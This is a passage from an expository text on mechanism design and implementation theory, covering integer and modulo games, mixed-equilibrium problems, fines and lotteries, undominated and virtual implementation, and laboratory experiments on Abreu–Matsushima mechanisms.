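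Jackson, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava proposed in 1994 that theorists use only mechanisms with the *best response property*: in every state, each player has a best reply to whatever he or she expects the others to do, including choosing at random. Integer games lack this property, but every finite mechanism has it, because at least one message on a finite list must do as well as all the others. The modulo game is finite, so it has the property, but it has a different problem.

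### When everyone picks a number at random

If one player in a three-player modulo game picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the remainder is equally likely to point to any of the three players, whatever numbers the other two name. If everyone picks this way, nobody can improve their chance of winning. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) takes a method for allocating items and uses this fact to replace its random draw with a game in which the participants name integers. That game is in equilibrium when two or more of them choose uniformly at random.

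In the canonical mechanism, the same fact produces a bad equilibrium. Take the majority vote between *x* and *y* again, and write (*x*, *y*, *y*) for the state in which voter 1 prefers *x* and the other two prefer *y*. Suppose this is the true state, so *y* is right. All three voters pick their integers uniformly at random, and the rest of their messages are as follows:

| | True favourite | Outcome announced | State announced |
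|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *x* | *x* | (*x*, *y*, *y*) |
| Voter 2 | *y* | *y* | (*y*, *y*, *y*) |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *y* | (*y*, *x*, *y*) |

Because no two voters announce the same outcome and state, the planner uses the modulo game. Each voter wins it with probability 1/3, so *x* is chosen a third of the time.

While the modulo game continues, changing an integer makes no difference, and each voter is already asking for his or her favourite. A voter can end the game only by copying someone else's outcome and state, which makes the third voter the lone dissenter.

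- If voter 1 copies voter 2 or voter 3, everyone is asking for *y*, and *y* wins for certain.
- If voter 2 copies voter 3, voter 1 is the dissenter and asks for *x*. Voter 1 prefers *y* in the announced state, so the planner grants the request and *x* wins for certain. The same happens if voter 3 copies voter 2.
- If voter 2 or voter 3 copies voter 1, the modulo game continues, because *x* is not right in the state (*x*, *y*, *y*). But now two voters are asking for *x*, so its chance rises to 2/3.

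No voter gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. If voters 2 and 3 both reported the true state, the planner would refuse voter 1's request and choose *y*, but neither can bring this about alone. Maskin's proof assumes that each player knows which integers the others will name and can pick the winning one, so it does not cover this equilibrium.

Mezzetti and Renou (2010) argue in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* that a mixed equilibrium doesn't require voters to choose at random, because a mixed strategy can also represent what other people expect from a player who makes a definite choice. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost every mixed equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of a similar game in which players make definite choices but are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Mixed equilibria also predict behaviour well in some laboratory games. Random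 numbers are especially plausible in the modulo game, because a voter who has no idea what the others will name has no reason to prefer any number.

### Requests that depend on what the others announce

Going back to an integer game does not by itself rule out bad mixed equilibria. Maskin and Sjostrom attribute this to each player having to announce a single outcome for use in different situations. Suppose Alice's favourite is gas, and the other players choose their messages at random. If they disagree, she can get gas by asking for it and naming a high integer. If they all agree on oil, the planner will refuse a request for gas but grant one for coal, which she prefers to oil. Since she can't tell which will happen, she may do best to ask for coal and give up her chance of gas. The outcome may therefore not be her favourite even when she could have started the integer game.

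Maskin's modified mechanism lets players make their requests conditional. Each player announces an outcome, a state, a positive integer and a list. For every outcome *a* and state θ on which the others might agree, the list names the outcome the player would ask for instead. It must be one that the player ranks no higher than *a* in θ. For three or more players, the rules are:

1. If all players but one announce the same right outcome *a* for the same state θ and the integer 1, and the remaining player also announces 1, the planner carries out *a*.
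2. If the remaining player announces a higher integer, the planner carries out the request on that player's list for *a* and θ.
3. In all other cases, the player with the highest integer gets the outcome he or she announced.

A player now loses nothing by listing the best permitted request for every possible consensus, announcing his or her favourite outcome and naming a very high integer. Even if the others' integers have no upper limit, the player can make the chance that someone else names a higher one as small as desired. So in any equilibrium, mixed or not, a consensus outcome must be the best that each player could have asked for, and any other outcome must be the favourite of at least *n* − 1 players. Monotonicity and no veto power then ensure that the social choice rule selects the outcome, as in the original proof. The mechanism eliminates the unwanted mixed equilibria, but it still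 depends on unlimited integers and so violates the best response property.

### A rule that defeats every finite mechanism

Jackson used an example with two players to show that a finite mechanism cannot always replace the integer game.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's ranking | *a*, *b*, then *c* and *d* tied | *a*, *b*, then *c* and *d* tied |
| Player 2's ranking | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* | *b*, *a*, then *c* and *d* tied |
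| Right outcome | *a* | *c* |

The rule is monotonic. When the state changes from 1 to 2, *a* falls below *b* in player 2's ranking, and in the other direction *c* falls below *d*. The following mechanism implements the rule if players never choose at random:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Centre | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| Bottom | *d* | *d* | *c* |

In state 1, both players want *a*, and the only pure equilibria are the two cells that contain it. In state 2, none of the four top-left cells is a pure equilibrium, because player 1 always wants to move to *a* and player 2 to *b*. The only pure equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives *c*. But if player 1 chooses Top or Centre with equal probability, and player 2 does the same with Left and Middle, they get *a* or *b* with equal probability. Neither gains by switching, and both prefer this lottery to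 *c*.

Adding more messages won't help as long as the mechanism stays finite. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) summarises Jackson's proof. The proof starts with any finite mechanism that implements the rule in pure strategies, and restricts each player to the messages that lead to *a* or *b* for at least one message of the other player. Such messages exist because the mechanism has an equilibrium in state 1 that leads to *a*. For every remaining message of one player, the other has a remaining message that leads to *a* or *b*.

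This smaller game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state 2, perhaps a mixed one. That equilibrium must give *a* or *b* with positive probability. Otherwise both players would be certain of an outcome they rank last, and either could do better by switching to a message that sometimes leads to *a* or *b*. Neither player would gain by using a discarded message, which can lead only to *c* or *d*. So the same strategies are an equilibrium of the full mechanism in state 2, where only *c* is correct.

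Jackson's rule is perverse because in state 2 it selects an outcome that both players rank last. This makes the unwanted equilibrium hard to dismiss, since the players have a shared interest in reaching it. To do without integer games, a planner must therefore accept a different definition of successful implementation or know more about the players' preferences.

### Right outcomes that arise only by chance

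Mezzetti and Renou change the definition. Maskin requires every right outcome to result from a pure equilibrium. For them it is enough that each right outcome occurs with positive probability in some equilibrium, provided no equilibrium ever produces a wrong one. Their example has two players with these rankings:

| | Player 1, state 1 | Player 2, state 1 | Player 1, state 2 | Player 2, state 2 |
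|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *b* | *c* | *a* | *c* |
| Second | *a* | *a* | *d* | *d* |
| Third | *c* | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Worst | *d* | *d* | *b* | *b* |

Only *a* is right in state 1, but all four outcomes are right in state 2. The rule is not monotonic, because both players rank *b* last in state 2, so it can't have fallen when the state changes to 1. A small mechanism nevertheless works under the new definition:

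| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *a* | *b* |
| Bottom | *d* | *c* |

In state 1, Top is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response is Left, so the only equilibrium gives *a*. In state 2, both *a* and *c* are pure equilibrium outcomes, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which all four outcomes can occur. Only this mixed equilibrium can give *b*. It is not an equilibrium in state 1 because player 1 ranks *d*, another of its possible outcomes, lower in state 1 than in state 2.

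Mezzetti and Renou show that any rule implementable in this sense must satisfy *weak set-monotonicity*. This condition requires that if none of the outcomes that are right in θ falls in anyone's ranking between θ and θ′, all of them are still right in θ′. An outcome also counts as falling if a player who strictly preferred it to another becomes indifferent between them, so the authority may now drop oil when Bob becomes indifferent between oil and gas. The strict Pareto criterion satisfies weak set-monotonicity, even though no monotonic rule can meet that criterion if people may be indifferent.

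For three or more players, a slightly stronger version of weak set-monotonicity, together with no veto power, is sufficient if the planner can put limits on how strongly players may prefer one outcome to another. When the players agree on a state, the planner draws one of its right outcomes at random. Mezzetti and Renou's general mechanism still uses an integer game, which they concede is not entirely satisfactory, but they also give conditions under which a finite mechanism is enough. When rankings are strict, their approach gains nothing for social choice functions, which have only one right outcome in each state, because weak set-monotonicity is then the same as Maskin's condition.

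### Fines in place of integers

Chen and colleagues keep Maskin's definition of success but assume more about preferences. Players maximise expected utility, and each player's utility is the value of the outcome plus any money received. They also assume that the planner can use lotteries and that there are finitely many states. Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function, even when players can use mixed strategies, if and only if the function is monotonic. The result holds with as few as two players and does not require the no-veto-power condition.

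The planner prepares two things in advance:

- *Challenges.* For each state that might be announced and each set of tastes a player might have, the planner looks for a test alternative. The player must rank it no higher than the announced state's right outcome if that state is true, but strictly higher with the tastes in question. The planner can choose the alternatives so that no player gains by claiming one meant for different tastes.
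- *Dictator lotteries.* Each player has one lottery for each set of tastes he or she might have, and strictly prefers the one for his or her true tastes. A fine built into these lotteries makes them worse than any normal outcome.

Each player then makes a *taste report*, about his or her own tastes, and a *state report*, about everyone's. The planner draws an ordered pair of players at random, say Bob and then Alice, and proceeds as follows:

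1. If Bob's and Alice's state reports agree, and Alice's taste report gives her no challenge to them, the planner carries out the right outcome for the reported state.
2. If their state reports differ, or Alice's taste report gives her a challenge to Bob's, the planner uses one of their dictator lotteries with a small probability ε. Otherwise Alice gets her test alternative, or the right outcome for Bob's reported state if she has no challenge.
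3. If Bob's state report describes a combination of tastes that cannot occur, the planner uses one of their dictator lotteries.

The planner also compares what the two state reports say about Alice's tastes. If they differ, Alice pays a fine larger than she could gain from any change of outcome. Bob receives the same amount if his version of her tastes matches her taste report and pays it otherwise. The planner makes the same comparison for Bob's tastes and for every other pair of players.

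A player's taste report never affects his or her own payments. When it affects the outcome, the dictator lotteries make telling the truth strictly better than lying.

To see how these parts work together in the energy problem, suppose Alice and Bob also care about money, and the true state is 2, but both name state 1 in their state reports. Unless someone challenges these reports, the outcome will be oil. Alice can challenge them by reporting her true tastes, because she prefers nuclear power to oil in state 2 but not in state 1. Once she does, the taste reports affect the outcome, so both players report their tastes truthfully. Bob can now collect a payment by correcting the part of his state report about Alice, and she must then correct the same part of hers to avoid the fine. The same happens with the reports about Bob. Both players end up naming state 2 in their state reports, and the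 outcome is gas.

Chen and colleagues' proof uses the same reasoning to rule out bad equilibria in general. They first show that in any equilibrium all state reports name the same state. If somebody challenged that state, the taste reports would matter and would therefore be true, and the fines would then make the state reports true as well. But a true state can't be challenged when the taste reports are true, because the test alternative would have to be both no better and strictly better than the right outcome for the same player. So there are no challenges in equilibrium. If the agreed state led to the wrong outcome, monotonicity would give some player a profitable challenge, so the outcome must be right. Nobody pays a fine, and the argument never requires players to guess which of several messages the others will send.

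Much of this machinery exists only to deal with mixed strategies. If there are at least three players and none of them randomizes, the planner can ask everyone for the state. A lone dissenter gets a test alternative, and the next player in a fixed order pays a large fine, which they can reduce or avoid by copying the dissenter. If the disagreement is wider, everyone outside a unique largest group pays a smaller fine. Reports are therefore unanimous in every equilibrium, and monotonicity ensures that the outcome is one the rule allows, even if the unanimous report is false. Like the modulo game, however, this simpler mechanism has unwanted mixed equilibria.

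The planner can use money to punish disagreement, but money also makes monotonicity easier to satisfy. A change in how much Alice would pay to have gas instead of oil can provide a test alternative even if her ranking of the energy sources stays the same. But the planner must be able to impose fines that outweigh everything else at stake, and must know how much each possible type of player values each outcome.

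The fines can be as small as the planner likes if there are at least three players and the rule is monotonic even when the alternatives don't include money. With two players, this also works if some outcome is always the worst for both. Outcome *c* is always the worst for both players in Jackson's example, so even tiny fines are enough to implement his rule with a finite mechanism if utility takes the assumed form.

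Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, extend the result to players whose choices may be linked, for instance because they all respond to the same signal. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player learns which message to send and, given what this suggests about the others' messages, has no reason to send a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the planner has more bad equilibria to rule out. They do this with a finite mechanism for any monotonic social choice function, again using lotteries and fines. In their mechanism, a player can even challenge his or her own report of the state, and the other players then have a reason to expose the lie. Correlated equilibria matter because simple learning rules tend to lead to them.

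These finite mechanisms all assume complete information. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists finite, direct mechanisms for players with private information among the field's main unsolved problems.

### Players whose expectations may be wrong

*Rationalizability* drops Nash equilibrium's requirement that players forecast one another correctly. It assumes only that they do the best they can given their forecasts, and that this is common knowledge. To find the rationalizable messages, one deletes every message that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will send, then repeats this with the messages that remain.

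A mechanism *rationalizably implements* a social choice function if, in every state, every combination of rationalizable messages leads to the outcome the function selects. This rules out bad mixed equilibria, because any message that players use in an equilibrium is rationalizable. Maskin's energy mechanism meets this condition, because in each state one player has a message that is best whatever the other does, and the other player has only one best reply to that message.

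Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011), in *Rationalizable implementation*, proved that such a function must satisfy *strict Maskin monotonicity*:

> If *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), then some player ranks some outcome or lottery *y* strictly below *f*(θ) in θ but strictly above *f*(θ) in θ′.

Maskin's own condition allows the player to be indifferent between *y* and *f*(θ) in θ. The stricter condition is necessary because all rationalizable messages in θ must lead to *f*(θ). At least one of these messages must stop being a best reply in θ′, or they would all still be rationalizable there and would give the wrong outcome. So some player must have a deviation that leads to an alternative *y* that he or she strictly prefers to *f*(θ) in θ′. If the player were indifferent between *y* and *f*(θ) in θ, the deviation would also be a best reply in θ, and therefore rationalizable, even though it leads to *y*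 instead of *f*(θ).

Jackson's rule satisfies ordinary monotonicity but fails the strict version. When state 2 changes to state 1, outcome *c* falls only relative to *d*, and player 2 was indifferent between the two in state 2. Nothing is strictly worse than *c* for either player in state 2, so no other test alternative exists. No mechanism of any size can rationalizably implement the rule without money.

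Strict monotonicity is also sufficient, even without no veto power, if the function selects a different outcome in every state and never selects an outcome that is the worst possible for some player. *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions* (Xiong, 2023) explains how Bergemann and colleagues adapted the canonical mechanism. A lone dissenter announces an integer *k* and gets the requested outcome with probability (*k* − 1)/*k* and an inferior one otherwise. The winner of the integer game faces a similar lottery. Because a higher integer always improves the odds, players who think they might be the lone dissenter or win the integer game have no best reply. Their messages are therefore not rationalizable, which leaves only agreement. So this mechanism depends even more directly on the feature Jackson objected to.

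Xiong found the exact condition for three or more players without these extra assumptions. Suppose the right outcome in some state is the worst one for player 4. Any other outcome would be at least as good for player 4, so if player 4 could change the outcome by sending a different message, that message could be rationalizable too. The planner must therefore ignore player 4 in that state, but doesn't know whether it is the true state.

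In one of Xiong's examples, the right outcome in each of three states is best for three players and worst for the fourth, a different one each time. The planner ignores player 4 if the other three report state 1, player 3 if the others report state 2, and player 2 if the others report state 3. Xiong calls the general condition *strict event monotonicity*. Its definition involves deleting messages in rounds, as in rationalizability. The condition reduces to strict monotonicity when no outcome the social choice function selects is the worst for anyone and every state has a different right outcome.

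Xiong also shows that some social choice functions can be rationalizably implemented, but only by mechanisms in which players sometimes have no best reply. Requiring the best response property therefore rules out rationalizable implementation of these functions.

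## Going beyond monotonicity with dominated strategies and lotteries

Monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation because, when preferences change, the messages that led to an outcome remain best replies if that outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking. But a message can remain a best reply and still become weakly dominated, meaning that another message never does worse and sometimes does better. If players never send weakly dominated messages, the planner can eliminate the old outcome. A Nash equilibrium in which nobody sends a weakly dominated message is an *undominated Nash equilibrium*.

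Maskin's modified energy example shows how this works. The states differ only in that Alice prefers coal to nuclear power in state 1 and nuclear power to coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, which no mechanism can achieve in Nash equilibrium. A small one succeeds if the players avoid dominated messages:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
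| Alice: Bottom | oil | nuclear |

Alice's choice matters only if Bob plays Right, in which case Top gives coal and Bottom gives nuclear power. She prefers coal in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, so Top dominates Bottom in state 1 and Bottom dominates Top in state 2. In state 1, Bob expects Top and plays Left, because he prefers oil to coal. In state 2, he expects Bottom and plays Right, which gets him nuclear power, his favourite.

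Top and Left is still a Nash equilibrium in state 2, as Maskin's proof implies. To dismiss it, we have to assume that Alice avoids Top even when she is sure that Bob will play Left and she would lose nothing by playing Top. She would also like Bob to believe that she will play Top, because that equilibrium gives her oil, which she prefers to the nuclear power she gets in the undominated one.

### Almost any rule

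Palfrey and Srivastava showed in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies* (1991) that, with this small change of assumption and at least three players, a planner can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, unless some players are indifferent among all outcomes. Their theorem covers plurality rule and the ordinary Pareto criterion, neither of which is monotonic.

Maskin and Sjostrom state the underlying condition, *property Q*. Whenever the rule selects different outcomes in two states, some player must rank some pair of outcomes differently in those states, and must not be indifferent over all outcomes in the second state. This reversal can involve any two outcomes, even two that the rule never selects, whereas monotonicity requires a reversal that involves the outcome the rule drops. Utilitarianism still fails property Q because it is not ordinal.

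Palfrey and Srivastava's mechanism has players report their own tastes twice, once as part of a report about everyone and once separately. If all players but one agree on the state and a right outcome, the planner carries out that outcome. Otherwise a modulo game determines the outcome. In some cases, the planner uses one of a player's two reports to pick the better outcome for that player from two that other players have named. The player also names a number, and the higher it is, the more often the planner uses the separate report.

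The separate report has no other use, so telling the truth there dominates lying. Suppose a player tells the truth there but lies in the report about everyone. Naming a higher number makes the planner use the false report less often and has no other effect, so a higher number always dominates a lower one. Every message containing the lie is therefore dominated by one with the same lie and a higher number, which is dominated in turn by one with a still higher number.

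Refinements can also remove good equilibria. Sjöström found a rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium but not in *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, a refinement that requires messages to remain best replies when others make rare mistakes. Undominated equilibrium causes no such loss if there are at least three players. Yamato showed this by modifying the canonical mechanism so that all its Nash equilibria are undominated.

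### Giving people the opposite of what they want

Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) examines mechanisms that rely on dominance alone. A mechanism implements a rule in undominated strategies if the outcomes players can reach with undominated messages are exactly those the rule selects. The paper shows that a planner can use infinite chains of messages, each dominated by the next, to implement almost any rule, including one that selects the opposite of what both players want.

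Alice and Bob both prefer gas in one state and oil in the other, and a perverse authority wants to give them the one they like less. In the mechanism, Alice reports "gas" or "oil" as her favourite and may add a whole number, which can be negative. Bob either stays silent or names a whole number.

| Alice's message | Bob stays silent | Bob names a number |
|---|---|---|
| "gas" | oil | gas |
| "gas" and a number | oil | gas if Bob's number is higher, otherwise oil |
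| "oil" | gas | oil |
| "oil" and a number | gas | gas if Bob's number is higher, otherwise oil |

Suppose Alice and Bob both prefer gas. If Alice reports "gas", adding a number can only hurt her. If she reports "oil", adding a number can only help, and a lower number helps more often than a higher one. There is no lowest whole number, so every message that contains "oil" is dominated by another. Plain "gas" is undominated because no other message guarantees her gas whatever number Bob names.

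Bob always does at least as well with a higher number, and there is no highest number, so all his numbers are dominated too. Silence is undominated because it is his only way to get gas if Alice sends a plain "oil". That leaves "gas" from Alice and silence from Bob, and the authority carries out oil. If both prefer oil, the same reasoning leaves "oil" from Alice and silence from Bob, and they get gas.

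Neither player is making a best reply. Suppose both prefer gas. If Bob is silent, Alice could get gas by reporting "oil", and if Alice reports "gas", Bob could get gas by naming any number. The theory rules out these messages only because a slightly better one always exists. A player who can't find a best message has no good reason to choose one that may be worse than all of these.

### Bounded mechanisms

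Jackson proposed that theorists use only *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. This excludes Palfrey and Srivastava's mechanism but allows all finite mechanisms, because a chain of better and better messages must end when there are finitely many.

If a bounded mechanism implements a social choice function in undominated strategies, the function must be strategy-proof. To prove this, suppose every combination of the players' possible rankings can occur. Let *R* be Alice's true ranking and *R*′ another ranking she might report.

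1. Choose an undominated message *m*′ for an Alice with ranking *R*′, and undominated messages for the other players given their true rankings. Together these lead to the outcome that the function selects when Alice's ranking is *R*′.
2. Now consider *m*′ from the point of view of the true Alice. Either it is undominated for her as well, or, because the mechanism is bounded, some undominated message *m* dominates it. In either case, she has an undominated message that does at least as well as *m*′ against the others' messages.
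3. That message leads to the outcome the function selects for her true ranking. She therefore likes this outcome at least as much as the one she would get by reporting *R*′.

The second step fails in the perverse mechanism because an endless chain never reaches an undominated message. For rules that may select several outcomes, the same proof gives a weaker condition, which Jackson calls *strategy-resistance*. It requires that, for every outcome the rule could select if Alice lied, the rule selects some outcome for her true ranking that she likes at least as much.

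Some attractive rules meet this condition easily. The Pareto rule, for example, meets it when every ranking is strict, because each player's favourite outcome is then Pareto optimal. The rule therefore always selects something that Alice likes at least as much as anything she could get by lying. In *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019) proved that a bounded mechanism can implement the Pareto rule, settling a question Börgers raised in 1991. They extended the result to other rules that always include every player's favourite and satisfy a further condition about second choices.

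Boundedness restricts the planner much less if the players also reach a Nash equilibrium. The Top and Bottom mechanism is finite, yet the function it implements is not strategy-proof, because in state 2 Alice would rather have the outcome meant for state 1. The proof above doesn't apply because Bob's ranking is the same in both states but his equilibrium message differs.

### A simple mechanism for an exchange economy

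In 1994, Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava found a bounded mechanism for economies in which people always want more of the goods. It uses no integer or modulo game, and with two players it can implement any ordinal social choice function that always gives both of them something. As Maskin and Sjostrom describe it, each player either reports both players' tastes or offers the other a choice of two bundles.

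- If both report tastes, the planner checks what each says about the other against what the other says about himself or herself. A player whose report does not match gets nothing. A player whose report matches gets the bundle that the function prescribes for that player, based on the *other* player's report.
- If one player makes an offer, that player gets nothing. The other receives whichever of the two bundles is better according to the tastes he or she reported.
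- If both make offers, both get nothing.

Making an offer is dominated because you are sure to get nothing if you make one. Lying about your own tastes is also dominated, because this part of your report affects what you get only if the other player makes you an offer. Once both players tell the truth about themselves, each must also tell the truth about the other or get nothing. The only undominated equilibrium is therefore truthful.

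In the market example where Bob buys all the bread, the Walrasian rule leaves him with 2 units of wine in the first state but only about 1.7 in the second, where he cares more about bread. If the second state holds but both players report the first, Bob gets 2 units of wine, so he prefers this false consensus to a truthful one. Neither player can gain by reporting something else.

He gives it up only because Alice might offer him a choice between, for example, 6 units of each good and 8 units of bread with 3 of wine. His false report would get him the first, but his true utility, bread³ × wine, is higher for the second (1,536 against 1,296). Alice would have to give up everything she owns to make this offer. Maskin and Sjostrom call this the mechanism's most disturbing feature, since each player's only reason to be honest is that the other might send a dominated message.

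Sjöström's mechanism of the same year, for three or more players, avoids the problem. Each player reports their own tastes and those of two neighbours, and a message is dominated exactly when it misreports the sender's own tastes. Once these messages are deleted, players do strictly best to match what their neighbours say about themselves. The incentive to report one's own tastes truthfully therefore doesn't depend on the possibility that another player will send a dominated message.

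### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

A planner can also keep ordinary Nash equilibrium and accept a slightly imperfect result. In *virtual implementation*, which Matsushima introduced in 1988 and Abreu and Sen developed in 1991, the mechanism fully implements a rule that is as close to the desired one as the planner likes. That rule might give the right outcome with 97 per cent probability.

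In the modified energy example, suppose the authority replaces oil in state 1 with a lottery that gives oil a 97 per cent chance and each of the other sources 1 per cent. In state 2, it gives nuclear power 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Starting from the state 1 lottery, the authority can move the 1 per cent chance of coal to nuclear power. Alice dislikes this change in state 1, where she prefers coal to nuclear power, but likes it in state 2, so the new lottery is the test alternative that monotonicity requires. Starting from the state 2 lottery, the authority can move 1 per cent from nuclear power to coal, which Alice dislikes in state 2 but likes in state 1. The first test was not available when the authority wanted oil for certain in state 1, because there was no chance of coal to move.

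The general proof uses the same idea. A player who maximises expected utility values a lottery by a sum that is linear in its probabilities, so the player's indifference curves over lotteries are parallel straight lines (or flat surfaces if there are more than three outcomes). If the player's preferences over lotteries change, these lines tilt everywhere. Near any lottery that gives every outcome some chance, the planner can therefore find another that the player used to rank below it and now ranks above it. The no-veto-power condition also holds if the mechanism uses only such lotteries, because no player has a favourite among them; each would always prefer a little more probability on their best outcome. By Maskin's theorem, a planner with at least three players can then virtually implement any ordinal rule, as long as nobody is indifferent over all outcomes.

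Jackson raises two objections in his survey. The first is that the planner must sometimes enforce an outcome that everyone knows is wrong. If the lottery in the energy example produces coal, both players would prefer oil, and the authority does not want to impose coal. But if the players expect the authority to replace coal with oil, the 1 per cent chance of coal becomes a chance of oil. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in both states, so her response to moving that 1 per cent to nuclear power no longer distinguishes the states. A very small probability of a bad outcome is therefore harmless only if the planner really will impose that outcome.

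Jackson also objects to the assumption that preferences are linear in probabilities. Under expected utility, a 1 per cent chance of coal matters exactly a hundredth as much as certain coal, whatever else is in the lottery. People who treat such small probabilities as zero would not care whether the authority moved this chance from coal to nuclear power. The closer a planner wants to get to the right outcome, the smaller the probabilities on which the mechanism must rely.

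### Many small reports and one small fine

Virtual implementation doesn't need integer games. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) constructed finite mechanisms that virtually implement any social choice function when there are three or more players, under very weak assumptions about preferences. Players need only delete *strictly* dominated messages, which do worse than some other message whatever the other players do, and then repeat this with the messages that remain. Only the desired outcome survives, so there are no bad equilibria, pure or mixed.

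Each player first reports their own tastes, and a small chance of a dictator lottery, which Chen and colleagues also use, makes it strictly best to report these truthfully. The players also report everyone's tastes many times, and each set of reports decides only a small part of the outcome. The first player whose later reports contradict the opening ones pays a small fine. One false report can change the outcome only slightly, so even a small fine outweighs what a player could gain by being the first to lie.

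The debate over this mechanism has centred on a simple game that uses only the last part. Alice and Bob each choose red or blue. They get 200 points each if both choose red, 100 each if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the planner wants blue. The planner divides the game into ten pieces, each worth a tenth of these payoffs, and asks each player to write down ten choices at once. The player whose first red comes earlier in the list is fined 50 points. If their first reds come at the same position, both are fined.

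| Alice's choices | Bob's choices | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 red | 10 red | 150 | 150 |
| 10 red | 1 blue, then 9 red | 130 | 180 |
| 1 blue, then 9 red | 1 blue, then 9 red | 140 | 140 |
| 10 blue | 10 blue | 100 | 100 |

Starting with red is strictly dominated. If Bob starts with red, Alice can switch her first choice from red to blue, which loses her the 20 points for matching him but saves her the fine of 50. If Bob starts with blue, switching earns her 10 points for matching him and cannot make a fine more likely. So neither starts with red. Once both know this, the second choice becomes the first one that could bring a fine, and the same calculation rules out red there. After ten rounds of this reasoning, each player's only remaining strategy is to choose blue all ten times, and nobody pays the fine.

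The fine must be larger than 200 divided by the number of pieces, which is 20 points with ten pieces and 2 points with a hundred. The planner can therefore make the fine as small as desired by using more pieces, but the number of rounds of reasoning rises in proportion. With a hundred pieces, Alice must believe that Bob believes that she believes, and so on for about a hundred steps, that neither will choose a dominated message.

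In *Exact Implementation*, Abreu and Matsushima (1994) removed the small chance of a wrong outcome by allowing arbitrarily small fines as well as lotteries. With three or more players, their finite mechanisms can implement any social choice function exactly, though players must now delete weakly dominated messages too. The order in which they delete messages doesn't matter. Jain and Lombardi (2018) adapted the earlier construction to rules that may select several outcomes.

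### The dispute over a hundred rounds of reasoning

In *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) used the red and blue game to argue that players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point". The focal point is red, the obvious choice because it gives more points if both players choose it and is also less risky. Players have good reason to abandon that logic, because if both write ten reds, they each keep 150 points even after the fine, compared with 100 if they follow the theory.

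Abreu and Matsushima answered in *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992) that conventional decision theory accepts the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Common knowledge of rationality leads to paradoxes in some games where players move in turn, since a player may see another do something no rational player would do. In Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism everyone moves at once, so nobody has to make sense of such a move. They also suggested that a planner could explain the logic to the players beforehand. Their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would do fairly well in a careful experiment.

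Sefton and Yavaş (1996) ran an experiment, reported in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*. They scaled the payoffs up to 480 points for red and 240 for blue, set the fine at 90, and divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces in separate sessions of 30 people. Each person played 14 rounds for money, with a new opponent each time. The theoretical prediction is all blue for 8 and 12 pieces, where each piece is worth less than the fine. With 4 pieces, each is worth up to 120 points, and it is always best to copy one's opponent, so many different sequences can be equilibria.

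The results were almost the reverse. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 players chose all blue in the last round. In the sessions with 8 and 12 pieces, only about one sequence in thirty was all blue over the last seven rounds. Players typically wrote three or four blues and then red for the rest of the sequence, however long it was. Dividing the game more finely therefore reduced the share of blue choices.

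Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people apply the dominance argument for up to about four rounds. This fits the longer games, but it can't explain the 4-piece session, where copying is always best and so no sequence is dominated. The fine must have encouraged blue there in some other way, since players in a trial without it chose red 22 times out of 24.

Sefton and Yavaş's first experiment tested whether the mechanism could lead players to an outcome that was worse for everybody, which may seem unfair. They therefore ran a second experiment with a game in which both players do better with blue but red is safer. With the fine now at 160, theory again predicted all blue with 8 and 12 pieces, but not necessarily with 4. Over the 14 rounds, 43 per cent of sequences were all blue with 4 pieces and 38 per cent with 12. With 8 pieces, 11 of 30 players began with all blue, but nobody chose it in the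 last round. Going from 8 pieces to 12 helped this time, but most players still didn't follow the theory, even when it would have benefited them.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) returned to the original game, with ten pieces and a fine of 50, in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*. They compared the simultaneous mechanism with Glazer and Perry's (1994) sequential version, in which players choose in turn and the last to choose red pays the fine. Each version had five sessions of 16 or 18 people, who played three practice rounds and 14 for money.

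| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| All blue in the first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| All blue over all paid rounds | 15% of games | 10% of games |
| All blue in the last round | 30% of games | 18% of games |

Players understood the first step well. In the simultaneous version, 95 per cent of their sequences were undominated. They again began with three or four blues on average, but they added more with experience, unlike players in the earlier experiment with long sequences. Results differed greatly between sessions. Over the last seven rounds, two of the five simultaneous sessions never produced the predicted outcome, while one produced it in 59 per cent of games. With so few sessions, most of the differences between the two versions are not statistically significant.

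Katok and colleagues point out that people behave similarly in other games. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta found that players usually reach the equilibrium if it takes one or two rounds of dominance, but much less often if it takes three. This favours mechanisms such as Sjöström's, which needs only two. The mechanisms in Arya, Glover and Young's *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (1995) also need only two rounds of deleting strictly dominated messages, in certain settings where players have private information. The set of messages is small and doesn't grow as the planner gets closer to the desired outcome, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's planner must divide the game into smaller pieces whenever the fine is reduced.

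## Sequential mechanisms and slight doubt about the state

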